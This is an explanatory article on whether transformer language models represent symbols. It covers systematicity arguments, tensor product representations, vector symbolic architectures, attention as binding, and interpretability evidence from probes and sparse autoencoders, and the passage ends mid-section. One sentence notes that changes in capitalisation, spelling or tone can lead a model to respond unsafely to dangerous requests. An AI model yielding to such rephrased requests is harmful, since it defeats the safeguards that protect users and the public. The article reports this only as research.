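# How symbols are represented in transformer networks and how they might be represented in an AGI system

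## What is a symbol, and why is one hard to find in a neural network?

A symbol is a discrete unit that stays the same wherever it occurs, can fill different places in a larger structure, and is handled by rules that don't depend on what it stands for. For example, the digit 7 is the same in 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, its position determines what it contributes to the answer, and subtraction works the same way whether the numbers refer to apples or debts. Words, chess notation and the variables in a computer program are also symbols. For decades, artificial intelligence (AI) research consisted largely of writing programs that stored and rearranged symbols.

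Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, don't work that way, at least on the surface. Their input and output are text, which consists of symbols, but everything in between is arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Whether anything in those lists behaves like a symbol bears on how a language model can do algebra or write code, and on what might go on inside an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. The question is older than transformers. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have asked whether neural networks can represent logic and grammar for almost as long as they have used such networks to model the mind.

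### Four properties

The definition combines four properties, and a system could have some of them without the others. Stable identity means that John is the same unit in "John loves Mary" and in "Mary loves John". Free recombination means that familiar units can form new combinations. Binding to a role means that the system records which unit fills which role, so that it can tell the lover from the loved. Processing that ignores content means that a rule applies because of an expression's form, regardless of what its parts stand for. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) gives the example of an operation that takes anything of the form "P and Q" and returns P. It works on "it is raining and the shop is shut", and also when P is itself a long formula.

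Pictures lack such units. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum point out in *The Best Game in Town* (2023) that you can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave every other part standing. In a drawing of a pink square, the same patch shows both the pink and the square. Their paper defends the language of thought hypothesis, the idea that much thinking uses sentence-like representations. In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers divides that idea into two claims. He accepts that thoughts have structure but rejects the further claim that thinking is computation over symbols. A network could likewise have the first three properties without the fourth.

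Newell and Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the printed version of their Turing Award lecture, defines a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols and processes. The symbols are physical patterns that combine into expressions, and the processes create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the machine can affect the object or act in ways that depend on the object. Expressions must also last until some process explicitly changes or deletes them, as they easily can in ordinary computer memory.

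Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical claim. A generally intelligent neural network with nothing symbol-like inside would refute the "necessary" half, but one with symbols encoded in its vectors would support it, so good performance alone doesn't settle the question.

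### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the 1980s could not be models of the mind, and their argument still shapes the debate. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Someone who memorised sentences from a phrase book could know one without the other, but real speakers never have such gaps. The best explanation, they argued, is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different places, so anyone who has the parts and the way of combining them can think both.

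They contrasted two toy machines that infer "A" from "A&B". The first is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The second writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. On the tape, the expression "A&B" contains "A" as a part, and the same rule works for "C&D". In the network, the "A&B" node has no parts. Its label does, but the label is only there for people reading the diagram, and changing it doesn't affect how the machine runs. To infer "C" from "C&D", the network needs more nodes and another connection.

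They allowed that a network could handle symbols, since you can build a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, out of network units. But they thought that in such a network the symbols would explain the thinking, and the network would only implement them.

In reply, Griffiths and colleagues accept that new architectures alone didn't solve the problem, because networks trained on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalise systematically. But they argue that "piecemeal" no longer fairly describes today's large language models, which can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Some piecemeal behaviour remains. For example, a change of capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead a model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request.

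If the reply is broadly right, it supports two opposite conclusions. Griffiths and colleagues take it to undercut the inference from systematic behaviour to symbols, since a language model behaves systematically without built-in symbols. A follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn can apply the same inference to the language model and conclude that it must have symbols somewhere. More behavioural testing won't decide between these conclusions, so researchers have to examine the model's internal workings.

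### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary of words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that the model looks up in a table it learned in training. In a large model, the list has thousands of numbers. The model also gets information about the order of the tokens.

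The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. Klein (2025) explains in *What do Language Models Model?* that the weights stay the same whatever the text, so anything the model represents about a particular text is in the stream. An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one token position.

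Layers contain two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query from the vector at the current position, and a key and a value from the vector at each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head adds to the current position. In "the cats that chased the dog were", a head at "were" might match strongly with "cats" and copy over the information that the subject is plural. A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number (setting negative numbers to zero, for instance), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system then picks a token, appends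 it to the text and repeats the process.

Tokens are clearly symbols, and so are the entries in the embedding table. But once the first attention heads have run, the vector that began as "cats" also carries information from neighbouring tokens, so two occurrences of the word no longer have the same vector. The vector also doesn't usually contain a single number that represents "cat" or "plural". The code is distributed, meaning that each item is represented by a pattern over many numbers, which also help represent many other items.

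Klein doubts that the stream can hold the right kind of structure. He argues that human language needs formats richer than a list, such as trees and graphs, and that transformers support list-like formats at best. He drew his examples from the first GPT model, and he archived the paper as a draft he wasn't entirely happy with. He grants that programmers routinely build graphs out of simpler data types by adding the right operations, so a trained network might have done something similar.

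### The binding problem

One popular picture of activations is that each concept has its own vector and that the network represents several concepts by adding their vectors up. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, show where the simplest version of this breaks. Take made-up vectors with two numbers each: cats = (2, 0), chase = (0, 1), dogs = (1, 3). Then

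cats chase dogs = (2, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 3) = (3, 4)

dogs chase cats = (1, 3) + (0, 1) + (2, 0) = (3, 4)

Addition ignores order, so the two sentences get the same vector, and who chased whom can't be recovered from it. This is the binding problem. A transformer partly avoids it because the words start out at separate positions. But when one vector has to summarise the sentence, for example at the full stop, that vector must also encode the roles.

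Giving each word a separate vector for each role achieves binding but loses stable identity. Suppose cats-as-subject is (2, 0), cats-as-object is (0, 5), dogs-as-subject is (4, 1) and dogs-as-object is (1, 3), while chase stays the same. The two sentences now have different vectors, (3, 4) and (4, 7). But nothing connects (2, 0) with (0, 5), so whatever the network learns about cats as subjects it must learn again for cats as objects.

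Fodor and Pylyshyn had already found a worse problem. If we represent "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" by the features John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient, then "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" has the same features. To tell the two sentences apart, we need finer features, such as John-as-agent-of-loving-Mary. With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, that makes 1,000 × 100 × 1,000, or 100 million, features for simple sentences alone. Even these can't distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

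The network needs a general way to combine any item with any role and still get the item back. The best-known proposal is tensor product representations, which multiply each item's vector by its role's vector and then add the products. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object that the items lose their identity in the product.

### Three views of networks and symbols

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three positions in this debate. Eliminativism is the view that the success of neural networks lets us drop symbols from theories of thinking. On this view, symbols may roughly describe behaviour, but they don't describe what happens inside. (Fodor and Pylyshyn use the word for something more drastic, doing without mental representations altogether.) Implementationalism is the view that a network can behave like a symbol system only by being one, so a successful network must implement the symbols and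 rules exactly. Limitivism, which McCoy and colleagues trace to Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), is the view that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice.

Suppose a researcher finds what looks like the symbol for "cats" and edits the network to move it from subject to object. If eliminativism is right, the edit should be unreliable, because the symbol is only a loose summary of something else. If implementationalism is right, the edit should work every time, provided it is correctly aimed. If limitivism is right, it should work most of the time. McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism partly because their own edits to GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, had the predicted effect about 90% of the time.

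That inference is weaker than it looks, because a 10% failure rate could mean that the symbols are approximate, or that they are exact and the researchers located them imprecisely. McCoy and colleagues also don't specify which limit they mean, which could be more training, larger networks or finer numerical precision. Until someone specifies the limit and shows that errors shrink as networks approach it, almost any score between chance and perfection is consistent with limitivism.

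Griffiths and colleagues take another middle position. They use symbols to describe the problem that a mind or network has to solve, and neural networks to describe how it solves that problem. They admit that nobody has a settled account of when one system counts as implementing another.

### What probes and interventions can establish

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. For example, they might collect activations from thousands of sentences, label each one by whether the subject is singular or plural, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. A high score shows that the probe can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's remark about labels also applies here, because "plural subject" is the researcher's name for a pattern, and the model might run identically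 without that pattern. A powerful probe may even work out the property itself from other information in the activations. A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it may be in a form too complicated for that probe.

Klein distinguishes a representation's content from its format. A photograph of a graph carries the same information as a graph in a computer's memory, but you can't add an edge to the photograph and have the right nodes appear. Similarly, even if a probe could read a whole syntax tree out of an activation, the model might not have anything it can operate on as a tree.

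In a causal intervention, a researcher edits an activation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. McCoy and colleagues took the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moved "clever" from the subject to the object, and found that the model then behaved as if the lawyer were clever. This is much better evidence than a probe's score, because it shows that the model's behaviour depends on the edited structure.

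An editing experiment covers only the sentences and edits that the researchers tried. An edit can push an activation into a state that no real text would produce, where the model's reaction is a poor guide to how it normally works. A failed edit may only mean that another part of the network carries a second copy of the information. A component can also control behaviour without being a symbol. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Templeton and colleagues, who strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" component and found that the model kept bringing up the bridge. The component clearly affected behaviour, but the experiment didn't test whether it could be the subject of one clause and the object of the next. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, deliberately sets a weaker standard, "near-discrete" processing, which requires a small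 part of the network with an interpretable causal role in handling one piece of linguistic information. Many components could meet that standard without being symbols in the full sense.

### Tests for a claimed symbol

Each of the four properties suggests an experiment, and each experiment has a result that would count against the claim.

| Property | Experiment | Result that counts against a symbol |
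|---|---|---|
| Stable identity | Find the pattern for an item in one kind of sentence, then edit it in quite different sentences | The edit works only in the contexts that supplied the pattern |
| Free recombination | Fit a description of the activations without ever showing it "scientist" as a subject, then apply it to sentences where "scientist" is the subject | The description fails on the missing combination |
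| Binding to a role | Swap the places of two items inside the activation and leave the items themselves alone | The model mixes up the items, or still answers as if nobody had moved them |
| Processing that ignores content | Pose one rule with familiar, invented and implausible content, and disable the component that seems to carry it out | Accuracy depends on the content, or the component matters for only some of it |

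Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply these tests, because people wouldn't pass them all perfectly. Griffiths and colleagues note that both humans and language models let world knowledge interfere when they judge whether an argument is logically valid. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, goes further and argues that discrete constituents and role-filler independence are a poor fit to human cognition in general. If he is right, a network that failed some of these tests might still think much as people do, though both would be worse symbol systems than a pocket calculator.

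## How can one vector hold several symbols in their places?

Adding word vectors loses track of who did what, and giving each word a separate vector for every role loses the word's identity. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed a code that avoids both problems, partly in answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He describes a structure as a set of fillers, each in a role. In "cats chase dogs", cats fills the subject role and dogs fills the object role. Every filler has one vector, f, which it keeps wherever it occurs, and every role has one vector, r. The code for the whole structure is

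f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The sign ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second. The sum is a tensor product representation, or TPR.

### A worked example

Let cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1). (The example leaves out the verb to keep the numbers small.) Each product is a table with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role:

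```
cats ⊗ subject = | 1   1 |      dogs ⊗ object = | 0   0 |
                 | 0   0 |                      | 1  −1 |
```

Adding the two tables gives the code for "cats chase dogs". Swapping the nouns and repeating the steps gives the code for "dogs chase cats":

```
cats chase dogs = | 1   1 |     dogs chase cats = | 1  −1 |
                  | 1  −1 |                       | 1   1 |
```

The sentences have different codes, although each noun had the same vector in both.

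To find the subject, you multiply the matrix by the subject's unbinding vector, whose dot product with the subject role is 1 and with every other role is 0. (You compute a dot product by multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding the results.) The subject's unbinding vector is (½, ½). Its dot product with the first row of the matrix for "cats chase dogs" is ½ + ½ = 1, and with the second row it is ½ − ½ = 0. The result is (1, 0), which is cats. The object's unbinding vector, (½, −½), gives (0, 1), which is dogs. Multiplying the other matrix by the same two vectors gives dogs as the subject and cats as the object.

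Smolensky proved that exact unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors of two numbers allow only two independent roles, so adding a verb role would require a third number in each vector. If there are more roles than numbers in each role vector, the recovered fillers contain traces of one another.

The role vector itself works as the cue, apart from scale, only when the two roles are at right angles. They are in this example, so multiplying by the subject vector returns (2, 0), which is cats at double strength. If the object role were (1, 0) instead, the subject vector would return (2, 1), a mixture of both nouns, while the correct unbinding vector, now (0, 1), would still return exactly cats.

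### Are the symbols still in there?

In the matrix for "cats chase dogs", the first column is cats + dogs and the second is cats − dogs, so no part of the matrix represents cats alone. With subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), each word would have had its own column. Many early networks kept symbols separate in this way. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had a separate block of units for each of seven letter positions. Smolensky treats such designs as special cases of his scheme and points out that a fixed linear map turns one kind of representation into the other. A network that only multiplies by fixed weights and adds would behave identically with either kind, but non-linear units, damage and learning can all make a difference.

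Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum's objection that the items lose their identity in the product therefore seems too strong. You can recover each noun exactly, and you can subtract cats ⊗ subject without changing dogs ⊗ object, much as you can delete one word from a sentence. You can also apply a rule without knowing which nouns are involved. Flipping the signs in the second column turns "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats", and it swaps any other pair of nouns in the same way, because it exchanges the two role vectors.

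A TPR doesn't guarantee discrete symbols, though. For example, the vector (½, ½) is a valid filler that is half cats and half dogs. McCoy and colleagues count such blends as an advantage, since language may have parts that aren't discrete. But if the subject must be exactly one noun, something other than the TPR has to ensure that.

The choice of roles matters too. Suppose a letter's role is defined by its neighbours, such as "between two a's". Then "aaa" and "aaaa" contain the same set of filler-role pairs, and the code can't distinguish them. Numbered positions solve this, but they become ambiguous when one matrix stores two strings at once, because "ab" plus "cd" has the same sum as "ad" plus "cb". Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this problem with "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally". Multiplying fillers by roles solves it only if the roles also specify which clause each name belongs to.

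Even a good TPR limits what a linear readout can extract from it. Take "cats run", "cats sleep", "dogs run" and "dogs sleep". The codes for "cats run" and "dogs sleep" add up to the same matrix as the codes for "cats sleep" and "dogs run", so a linear readout's outputs for the two pairs must have the same sum. It therefore can't output 1 for both phrases in the first pair and 0 for both in the second. Recognising particular combinations takes a non-linear step, such as a transformer's feed-forward layer.

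### Trees, and what they cost

A filler can itself be a structure. In a simple syntax tree, "cats" is the left branch of the sentence, and the right branch is the phrase "chase dogs". With one vector for left and another for right, the phrase is

chase ⊗ left + dogs ⊗ right

and binding this whole phrase to the right branch of the sentence gives

cats ⊗ left + chase ⊗ left ⊗ right + dogs ⊗ right ⊗ right.

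Each extra level multiplies the size of an item's code by the size of a role vector, so if fillers have n numbers and roles have m, an item at depth d takes n × mᵈ numbers. With 100 numbers per word and two per role, an item takes 200 numbers at depth 1, 3,200 at depth 5 and 102,400 at depth 10. Items at different depths also have codes of different sizes, so the network needs separate units for each depth. *Vector symbolic architectures for context-free grammars* (2020) points out that unlimited recursion requires infinitely many dimensions.

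An exact code can't avoid some of this growth, because a tree with two branches at every point has 2ᵈ places at depth d, and each place needs its own independent direction. But most real sentences fill only a few of those places, so a network that reserved room for all of them would waste nearly all of it.

In his analysis of trees, Smolensky gave every path, such as "left branch of the right branch", an independent role vector. He proved that linear maps can extract either branch of a tree or join two trees into one. The maps change the role vectors and leave the fillers unchanged. The same matrix therefore extracts a formula's left branch whether that branch is a single letter or a long formula. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that a network lacked this kind of operation unless it implemented a symbol system.

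Smolensky, however, thought that networks which merely implemented symbolic programs step by step would be just as brittle as the original symbol systems, so he hoped for processing that acts on the whole pattern at once. For instance, unbinding with a word's vector instead of a role vector shows in a single operation where the word occurs in a tree. If the word occurs twice, the result is the sum of the two role vectors.

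### Codes that stay the same size

Vector symbolic architectures (VSAs) avoid the growth by compressing each product back to the length of the original vectors, so the result of one binding can be used directly in another. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025), which describes a version of the programming language Lisp built on vectors, defines a VSA by a product that stays within one vector space, an approximate way to undo that product, and a measure of similarity between vectors.

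Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, used an operation called circular convolution. Two vectors of three numbers, c and x, have nine products between them. Convolution adds these up in threes, along diagonals that wrap around the edges of the table:

t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂

t₁ = c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂

t₂ = c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂

A matching operation, circular correlation, approximately recovers x from t and c. The first number it returns is c₀t₀ + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂, which works out as

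x₀(c₀² + c₁² + c₂²) + (x₁ + x₂)(c₀c₁ + c₁c₂ + c₀c₂).

Plate draws the numbers in each vector at random, with a mean of zero and a variance of one divided by the vector's length. In long vectors, the first bracket is then close to 1 and the second close to 0, so the result is roughly x₀ plus noise. To remove the noise, Plate adds a clean-up memory, which compares the result with every known item and returns the closest match. He says that a vector of 512 numbers can comfortably store three pairs drawn from 1,024 items, or about 60 bits. The clean-up memory also makes the final answer discrete, because it always returns a known item.

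Circular convolution of two vectors gives the same result in either order, as *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) notes. The left branch of a right branch would therefore have the same code as the right branch of a left branch. A common remedy is to shuffle the numbers in one vector in a fixed way before binding.

Kanerva's binary spatter codes use strings of 0s and 1s and bind them with exclusive or, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. Binding 1011 with 0110 gives 1101, and binding that with 1011 again gives back 0110. Gayler's *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience* uses multiply-add-permute (MAP), which binds two vectors by multiplying the numbers in the same position, stores several bound pairs by adding them, and shuffles a vector's numbers to protect it from the other two operations. If all the numbers are 1 or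 −1, multiplying by the same vector a second time also undoes the binding.

| Scheme | How it binds two vectors of length n | Size of the result | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | All pairwise products | n² | Exact if the roles are linearly independent |
| Holographic reduced representation | Products added along wrap-around diagonals | n | Approximate |
| Binary spatter code | Exclusive or | n | Exact for one pair, approximate for several |
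| Multiply-add-permute, with 1s and −1s | Products of matching numbers | n | Exact for one pair, approximate for several |

In Gayler's scheme a rule can also be a vector. To replace x with b, you bind them and multiply the structure by the result. Since x times x is all 1s, (x × b) × (x × y) = b × y for any y. But the same vector also turns any b already in the structure into x.

Careless encoding can still mix up objects. Gayler's example is a scene with a little star and a red star. If you encode it as little × star + red × star, you get (little + red) × star, which could also describe one little red star. His solution is to give each object a label computed by shuffling the object's contents. He also acknowledges that the VSAs of the time could fill in fixed templates but couldn't yet build new structures to suit each input.

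### In what sense are these all tensor products?

McCoy and colleagues state, citing earlier work, that all the major VSAs are special cases of a linearly transformed TPR:

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where W is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. To see why, take two short vectors, (a₁, a₂) and (c₁, c₂). Their tensor product contains a₁c₁, a₁c₂, a₂c₁ and a₂c₂. MAP keeps the first and last of these and drops the others. Circular convolution produces a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ and a₁c₂ + a₂c₁. Both operations only select or add products, so a fixed matrix can do either. Spatter codes fit once you write 0 as 1 and 1 as −1, because exclusive or then becomes multiplication. The fit covers only the binding and adding, however. To store several pairs, a spatter code takes a majority vote on each bit, and that step isn't linear.

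The relationship also concerns only how the code is made. VSAs don't gain the exact recovery of a full TPR, because W can discard information. In the worked example, circular convolution reduces four numbers to two, and both "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase cats" become (2, 0). Such collisions are very unlikely with long random vectors.

So if a linearly transformed TPR closely matches a trained model's activations, the model could be using any member of the family. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they claim only that models multiply fillers by roles and add the results.

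### Linear attention

Transformers have no built-in tensor product, but one simplified form of attention computes a TPR anyway. In ordinary attention, a function called softmax turns the match between the query and each key into positive weights that add up to 1. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed what happens without it. The output is then each value multiplied by its key's match with the query:

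v₁(k₁ · q) + v₂(k₂ · q) + …

The query appears in every term, so you can take it outside the sum:

(v₁ ⊗ k₁ + v₂ ⊗ k₂ + …) q

The part in brackets is a TPR in which the values are the fillers and the keys are the roles. The query is the unbinding vector. If the values are the vectors for cats and dogs, and the keys are the subject and object vectors from the worked example, the part in brackets is the matrix for "cats chase dogs", and the query (½, ½) retrieves cats.

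Practical linear transformers apply a function to the keys and queries and then rescale the result, but they store the same kind of sum. The keys and values come from training, whereas a designer chooses Smolensky's fillers and roles. The matrix stays the same size however long the text is, which saves memory but limits how much it can store. If each key has d numbers after the function is applied, at most d keys can be at right angles to one another, so storing more than d key-value pairs causes errors in retrieval.

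Simply adding pairs also makes it hard to change a value. Suppose a program sets x to 3 and later to 5. A memory that only adds will return a mixture of 3 and 5 when queried for x. Schlag and colleagues therefore have the model look up the old value first and write only the difference between it and the new value. The model learns how strongly to make each correction. At full strength, with a key of length 1, the new value replaces the old one completely. Smolensky suggested a similar correction rule in 1990, but the version he considered had to go through the stored pairs repeatedly.

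### Does ordinary attention bind symbols?

Most of this derivation doesn't apply directly to attention with softmax. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025) explains that softmax attention stores all its keys and values separately, so its memory grows with the text. Each key is paired with its value by their shared position, so the model never has to multiply them together. This is closer to a list of labelled entries than to several symbols in one vector.

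Softmax also turns differences between match scores into much larger differences in weight, so it can retrieve one item cleanly even when the keys are far from at right angles. With the overlapping roles from earlier, subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, 0), the query (10, 10) gives match scores of 20 and 10, and softmax gives cats a weight of about 0.99995. Linear attention with the same query would return twice as much cats as dogs.

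You can still write softmax attention as a TPR. The exponential in softmax is an infinite sum of powers of the match score, and each power is a dot product between a repeated tensor product of the key with itself and one of the query with itself. Apart from the final rescaling, softmax attention therefore reads from a TPR whose role vectors have infinitely many dimensions. But no computer stores that TPR, so we learn little from the equivalence about what the model's actual vectors contain.

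In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) makes the broader claim that keys act as roles, values as fillers, attention weights as "soft" unbinding, and the residual stream as a sum of many bound pairs. He argues that attention comes closest to a vector symbolic architecture (VSA) when keys are nearly at right angles, each query picks out only a few positions, and normalisation keeps the vectors on a consistent scale. He acknowledges that real models often don't meet these conditions.

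The analogy describes retrieval reasonably well, but it leaves out a step when applied to the residual stream. If a head looks up the subject and finds cats, it returns the value for cats without the key that marked cats as the subject. Something must add the role back before the result joins everything else in the stream.

An attention head's output matrix could mark a symbol's place. Each head multiplies the value it retrieves by its own output matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. Suppose one head retrieves the subject, f₁, at the full stop, and another retrieves the object, f₂. The stream then receives A₁f₁ + A₂f₂, where A₁ and A₂ are their output matrices. This is a linearly transformed tensor product representation (TPR) in which the first head has the role vector (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1). The same noun ends up in a different direction depending on which head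 retrieved it. A transformer can therefore build a TPR from its ordinary parts, provided that different heads retrieve the symbols for different roles.

Dhayalkar reports no experiments on whether trained heads do so. He proposes measuring how well a role cue recovers its filler, how quickly recovery gets worse as bindings are added, and how closely a head's behaviour matches known binding operations. Without these measurements, his account is hard to test, because he attributes a model's successes to good binding and its failures to poor binding. The measurements would let researchers check whether models whose heads score higher also confuse variables less often, as his account implies.

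McCoy and colleagues cite related evidence from a 2024 study by Knittel and colleagues, which found signs that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, uses parts of its architecture as role-filler theories suggest. They also cite 2025 work by Smolensky and colleagues showing that a TPR-based algorithm could explain how language models learn from examples in a prompt. This second result is theoretical, so it shows what a transformer could do but not what trained transformers have learned.

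## How are words, concepts and numbers stored in a transformer?

A tensor product representation needs a fixed vector for each filler. A transformer's embedding table has a fixed vector for each token, but a token often isn't a meaningful unit. Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", so if the model has a symbol for the whole word, it has to build it from those four tokens. It also splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

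### From pieces to words

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained separate probes at each layer to predict the current token and the tokens before and after it from an activation. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the first few layers, even for the current token. The probes could no longer read "Star" or "Wars" from the activation at "Wars". The same happened with words made of several tokens. The researchers call this pattern erasure, and they suggest that the model overwrites the pieces while it builds a representation of the whole.

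They also tried to use erasure to list the model's hidden vocabulary. They scored each stretch of text by adding up how far the probes' confidence in its tokens fell between layers 1 and 9, then subtracting any fall for tokens outside the stretch. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, of which 44.9% were words or named entities. But they found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the text, and for Llama 3 only 3–5% of the recovered sequences were words or entities. Erasure is therefore a poor way to find individual words. A low probe score also doesn't prove that the information about the pieces is gone.

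Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the activation at a word's last token represents the whole word. They made nonwords by shuffling tokens between real words, keeping word endings at the end. A simple classifier using Llama 2's activations could tell words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at the last token, compared with 61% at the second-to-last. So the difference between words and nonwords appears mostly once the word is complete.

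Next they took words that have their own token, such as "cats", and split them into pieces such as "ca" and "ts". At layer 15, the activation at the last piece was closer to the original word's embedding than to any other for more than 80% of words. When they introduced typos instead, the figure was about 40%.

A word like "northeastern" has no embedding of its own to compare activations with, so Kaplan and colleagues copied the activation of the word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word twice. With activations from layers 5–7, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of words, no layer's activation led the model to write the word.

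This comes close to the test for stable identity, because a pattern from one context still works in another. But repeating a word is an easy task. A harder test converted these activations into new entries in the model's vocabulary and briefly trained a small adjustment, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On Arabic Wikipedia, the model correctly predicted the new entries 40.2% of the time, almost as often as the original model predicted the first token of the same words (41.3%). On English Wikipedia, it was correct only 17.1% of the time, against 32.2% for the original. It often predicted the word's old first token instead.

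### Does the model look words up or assemble them?

Kaplan and colleagues think that attention first gathers the pieces of a split word and that the feed-forward layers then retrieve the whole word from a kind of internal dictionary. To test this, they split words such as "eating" and removed the feed-forward updates that matched the whole word. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random updates had little effect. Removing the matching updates also impaired the model's recall of facts. When country names were artificially split, the model named the right capital 88% of the time with all updates intact, 74% with random updates removed, and 41% with the updates that matched the country removed.

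Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two steps more precisely. Llama 2 recovers "poor" from "po" + "or" but fails to recover "error" from "err" + "or". The second piece is the same in both, so the model can distinguish the words there only through attention. Copying the layer 1 attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run moved the result 53% of the way to "poor", averaged over thousands of such pairs. For pairs that share the first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention brings in the first piece, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the second. They found the same two stages in all twelve models they examined.

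They also argue that the feed-forward layer blends the pieces continuously rather than retrieving a stored entry. Their evidence is that the word's representation improved smoothly as they increased the strength of the layer's output. But gradually strengthening a vector retrieved from a dictionary would also have a gradual effect. A better test would vary the layer's input and check whether its output switches suddenly from one word to another. The disagreement is also smaller than it sounds, since Kaplan and colleagues describe their dictionary as "soft" and allow several vectors to contribute to one word.

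The resulting word vector depends on how the word is split into tokens, and it is temporary. Llama 2 recognizes "ad" + "vanced" as one word, but after "advance" + "d" it predicts continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" began a new word. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, recovery declined in later layers, possibly because the activation increasingly represents the model's prediction of the next token. Busigin and Pinter could only study words that also exist as single tokens, which excludes the rare words and names for which this process matters most.

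### Features as directions

A word's vector has to carry many properties at once, such as being an animal and being plural. The linear representation hypothesis is that each property, or feature, has its own direction in activation space and that an activation is a weighted sum of these directions:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

Most features have a weight of zero for any particular text, so a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly (superposition), though this causes some interference.

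A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the list of features from the activations alone. It is a small network that researchers train separately from the language model. It converts an activation x into a long list of weights z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

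‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises large weights. The number λ sets the balance between them.

The second term matters because there are more features than dimensions, so many different sums give the same activation. Suppose x = (3, 4) and the SAE has three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild x exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a total weight of 7, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a total weight of 5. The penalty favours the second option, which uses one feature instead of two. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops this penalty and keeps only the k largest weights.

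Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports features in Llama 3.1-8B that respond to the last digit of a year. Such a feature responds to every tenth year, such as 1987 and 1997, while other features represent the decade. The last-digit feature looks like a symbol for a digit because it appears in combination with different decades.

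### Are these features really units of the model?

If the features belong to the language model, a second SAE trained from a different random starting point should learn them too. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two SAEs trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features.

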